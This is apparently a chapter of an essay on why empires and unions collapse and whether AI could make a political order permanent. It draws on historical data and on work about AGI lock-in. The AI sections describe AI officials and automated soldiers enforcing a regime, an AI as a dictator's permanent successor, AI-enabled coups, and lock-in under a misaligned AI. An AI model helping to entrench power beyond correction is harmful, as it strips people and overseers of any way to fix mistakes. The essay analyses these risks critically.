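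None of the cases in this section is a world government. Every empire in Ciliberti's data had neighbours, and he thinks competition with them helps explain why old empires were no safer than young ones. A world government would have no neighbours to invade it, arm its rebels or shelter its exiles, so it might last far longer. But without a common enemy, its members or provinces would have less reason to stay together. Historical averages are therefore a starting point, and we also have to ask which individual causes of collapse would remain.

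### What ends empires and unions

Empires are in danger each time the ruler changes. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for more than two thousand years, with a half-life of ten years. The average reign was therefore about 14 years, and an empire that lasted 220 years would go through about 15 successions. If each had a 5 per cent chance of destroying the empire, fewer than half of empires would survive all 15.

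Most disputed successions do much less damage than that. Of the 69 emperors who ruled the unified Roman Empire, 62 per cent died violently. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) models how long emperors survived and finds that their risk of death changed during a reign. The empire survived these killings because the generals who killed emperors usually wanted the throne for themselves or an ally.

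Subjects may also revolt, and the ruler's advantage shrinks as its technology spreads. In 1896 Ethiopia used imported rifles and artillery to defeat an Italian army that was trying to conquer it. Outside rivals can destroy an empire, as the Allies destroyed Nazi Germany's.

Some researchers think that the burden of administration eventually brings down every empire. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fit one equation to the territory of 14 empires. In their model, an empire has a constant drive to expand and an administrative burden that grows exponentially. It starts to shrink when the burden exceeds the drive. They estimate that the burden grew by about 7 per cent a year in the British Empire, and compare this with the growth of the Colonial Service from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

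The good fit is weak evidence for this explanation, because the equation makes every empire decline and the sample contains only empires that declined. The sample includes Nazi Germany and Napoleonic France, which fell to coalitions of enemies. The analysis also treats some sudden losses as probable errors in the records and smooths them out. One of these, Portugal's loss of 90 per cent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, was real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822.

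Unions have different weaknesses. Members can secede, as the southern American states did before the Civil War. They can enjoy the benefits without paying. Before 1787, the American Congress could only ask the states for money, and they often did not send it. The largest member can take over, as Athens did in the Delian League, which Greek cities formed against Persia in 478 BC. When Naxos tried to leave, Athens forced it back in, and by 454 BC Athens had moved the common treasury to its own city. A member can rearm in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a huge programme to make the weapons it had renounced.

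### Wendt's argument against a world empire

Alexander Wendt expects an imposed world order to fail even without outside enemies. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) argues that people and groups struggle for recognition as equals with rights of their own, and that those who are denied it keep fighting. Wendt also argues, drawing on Deudney, that rivalry between states produces ever more destructive weapons. This makes the fighting increasingly dangerous for states to ignore.

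Wendt expects this pressure to move the world through five stages. In the first, states recognise no limits on what they may do to one another. In the second, a society of states, they accept each other's right to exist but still go to war. The third, a world society, would protect individuals as well. In the fourth, states would defend one another through collective security, and in the fifth they would form a world state with a monopoly of legitimate force. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years.

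A world empire would also have a monopoly of force, but its subjects would keep resisting because it would deny them equal recognition. On Wendt's account, only a state that recognised everyone could be stable in the long run. This gives Deudney's preference for consent a practical basis as well as a moral one.

In 2005 Vaughn Shannon replied in the same journal that Wendt had left too little room for human choice. Both are constructivists, who hold that ideas and identities shape world politics. Shannon argued that if people make the international order, they can also reverse its progress, so a world state is possible but not inevitable.

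It is similarly doubtful that a world empire would fall, because wanting recognition doesn't give people the power to win it. Sparta held the Greeks of Messenia as serfs for about three centuries, despite their revolts, until an army from Thebes invaded in 369 BC and freed them. The subjects of a world empire would want freedom just as much, but there would be no outside state to help them.

### How AI could preserve a political order

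*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. It doesn't assume that anyone will build such an institution. The institution would need enough power at the start to defend itself against everyone else. A hegemon or a coalition of the major powers might have that much power.

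The founders would first have to preserve their goals. The wording of a written constitution stays the same, but later judges may read it differently. The founders could instead store an AI that understood their aims, or a detailed digital copy of a human mind, and their successors could ask it how to handle a new case. Digital storage makes accidental changes very unlikely. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given place each year. If the institution keeps three copies and repairs any copy that disagrees with the other two, the chance that at least two have an error at that place in the same year is about 3 in a million. More copies would lower that chance further.

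The institution would then need loyal officials and soldiers. AI systems that shared the founders' goals could fill these roles and monitor one another for changes in those goals. If one system's goals began to change, the institution could replace it with a stored copy. AI systems also don't age, so the institution could avoid fights over succession. A human dictator could even make such a system his permanent successor.

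Surveillance and automated soldiers would make revolts less likely, and a permanent AI ruler would end ordinary successions. These tools would do less to stop technology from spreading, because better algorithms would still make a ban on rival AI projects harder to enforce.

AI could also make administration much cheaper, but in the model by Roman and colleagues, a one-time saving would help only briefly. If AI cut the British Empire's burden to a tenth and the burden then resumed growing at 7 per cent a year, it would return to its old level in about 33 years. AI would have to slow the burden's growth to change the outcome permanently.

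The next table starts from Arbesman's mean of 220 years and shows how much of the total yearly risk AI would have to remove.

| Share of the yearly risk removed | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Almost none |
| Half | 10% | Almost none |
| 90% | 63% | 1% |
| 99% | 96% | 63% |

Removing one of the reasons orders end is not enough to make them last. If succession accounted for 30 per cent of the risk and AI eliminated that share, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise only from 1 to about 4 per cent. For a 63 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to fall to a ten-thousandth of its historical level. Finnveden and his co-authors do not rely on the historical rate, because they think AGI could remove the mechanisms behind it. Their forecast therefore depends on how well they have identified those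 mechanisms.

### What could still break it

The order's founders might fight each other before fixing its goals. If several officials or governments shared control of the AI, each would know that the final settings could last for ever. That would make compromise harder and make it more tempting to take sole control through the kind of AI-enabled coup discussed earlier. In 43 BC Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus agreed to share power over the Roman world. Octavian later pushed Lepidus aside, and twelve years after the agreement he defeated Antony at Actium.

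The AI might also change. It would have to learn new science and respond to situations its founders never imagined, and what it learned could alter how it understood their goals. Restarting it from an old copy would restore the original goals but erase what it had learned since. The institution could let it learn facts while keeping its values fixed, but facts and values are hard to separate. An AI told to protect "persons", for example, would have to decide whether that word included digital minds.

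Copying an AI doesn't correct a mistake in its original goals. If the founders gave the AI goals they didn't intend, every backup would contain the same goals, and systems that shared them wouldn't detect the error in one another. The result could be lock-in under a misaligned AI, with a very stable order that none of its founders wanted.

Finally, an unexpected shock could end the order. Ciliberti suggests that large empires usually collapse because of rare events, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. Scheffer's co-author Timothy Kohler thinks such shocks are often only triggers, whose effect depends on the society's internal condition. An order run everywhere by copies of the same AI might be especially vulnerable to such shocks, since a single flaw could disable every copy at once. Even if AI removed every other danger, an order that faced a fatal shock once in 2,000 years on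 average would have about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists this "lock-in" among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The claim about billions of years rests on reasoning about machines that do not exist yet. The weaker claim that AI could help a regime outlast its founder by a few centuries requires far less of the technology, and a regime that lasted that long would still be a worry for the people living under it.

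### The same tools in a union

An AI monitoring system that all members had inspected could also act as the guarantor that Walter thinks civil war settlements need to last. It could search for secret weapons programmes, report violations to all members at once and apply penalties agreed in advance. This would make it harder to rearm in secret. It would also reduce free riding if, for example, the system limited a member's use of advanced chips until that member paid its share.

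Secession would be harder to handle. A system that enforced the union's limits on weapons could keep enforcing them on a member that left, so that member could govern itself without threatening the others. But it would have to accept inspectors from a union in which it no longer had a vote. If the union refused to let members leave, its automated forces might prevent a civil war by making resistance hopeless, but the union would then hold its members much as an empire does.

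Capture by the largest member is the hardest case. As with an agreement on chips, AI could make a violation obvious, but the other members would still need enough power of their own to stop it.

Members' relative strength would change as well. The United States reassigns seats in its House of Representatives every ten years to reflect population, and an AI union could use a formula to adjust members' votes or contributions. This might prevent the kind of imbalance that ended the Philadelphian system. But members would have to agree on the formula before they knew whom it would favour, and a member that later lost out under it might want to break the agreement.

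A union could also be too good at enforcing a bad agreement. In March 1861, the American Congress tried to stop the country from breaking up by approving a constitutional amendment to protect slavery in the states where it existed. The amendment would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in those states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. If they had, and an AI system had enforced the amendment as its drafters intended, both the union and slavery might have lasted longer.

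### Durability and the chance to correct mistakes

How long an order lasts is a poor measure of its value. Sparta's control over the Messenians and slavery in the United States both lasted a long time. A short-lived order can do good if it prevents a war until a better arrangement is possible.

An order that cannot fall or change cannot be corrected, even if its founders are sincere and well informed. Kant wanted a peaceful league of free republics, but in 1797 he classed women and servants as passive citizens who could not vote. If the founders of his league had permanently fixed his opinions in its constitution, women and servants would still have no vote. People today probably hold some views that later generations will find just as unacceptable, and we can't identify them all in advance.

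The procedure that lets a union correct its mistakes can also remove the protections that hold it together. If a simple majority could change everything, it could abolish the minority's votes or lift the ban on preparing a disarming strike.

One compromise is to entrench a few limits and leave the rest open to change. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish respect for human dignity, democracy or the division of the country into states, while parliament can amend most of its other provisions by a two-thirds majority. A world union could entrench its members' votes and the restraints on domination in the same way. Even entrenched rules need interpreting. In Germany, judges who serve for twelve years do this, and their successors may disagree with them. An AI that interpreted the rules for ever exactly as their drafters intended would remove that way of correcting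 the rules.
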